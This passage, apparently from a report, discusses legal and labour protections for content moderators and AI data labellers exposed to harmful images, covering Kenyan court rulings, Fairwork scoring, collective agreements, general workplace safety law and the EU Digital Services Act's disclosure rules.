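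*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi says her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months without steady income. A moderator in that position can't easily turn down a project to avoid harmful images.

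Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores data-labelling companies, including Sama, against voluntary labour principles and publishes the results. Clients can use the scores to choose a better supplier, but a company that scores badly doesn't have to change anything. Kenya's 2025 outsourcing policy proposes a "Decent Work Toolkit", which would also need legal force before a reviewer could rely on it in court.

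Collective agreements can be stronger because they may bind the employers that sign them. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from these agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. A union could use one to set a daily limit on graphic images, or to require employers to lower reviewers' quotas when they shorten working hours.

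No country seems to have a law that limits how many hours a day someone can review harmful images. General safety laws apply instead. Employers in the European Union must assess risks to workers' health, including mental health, and take steps to reduce them. Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act also imposes general duties. Neither sets a daily limit for this work, so a reviewer who has seen violent images for eight hours has to persuade an inspector or judge that this was too much.

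The law is more specific about disclosure, at least for social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each EU language, and what training and support those people receive. The Act doesn't require an AI developer to publish how many people labelled images for a training-data filter or what they saw.
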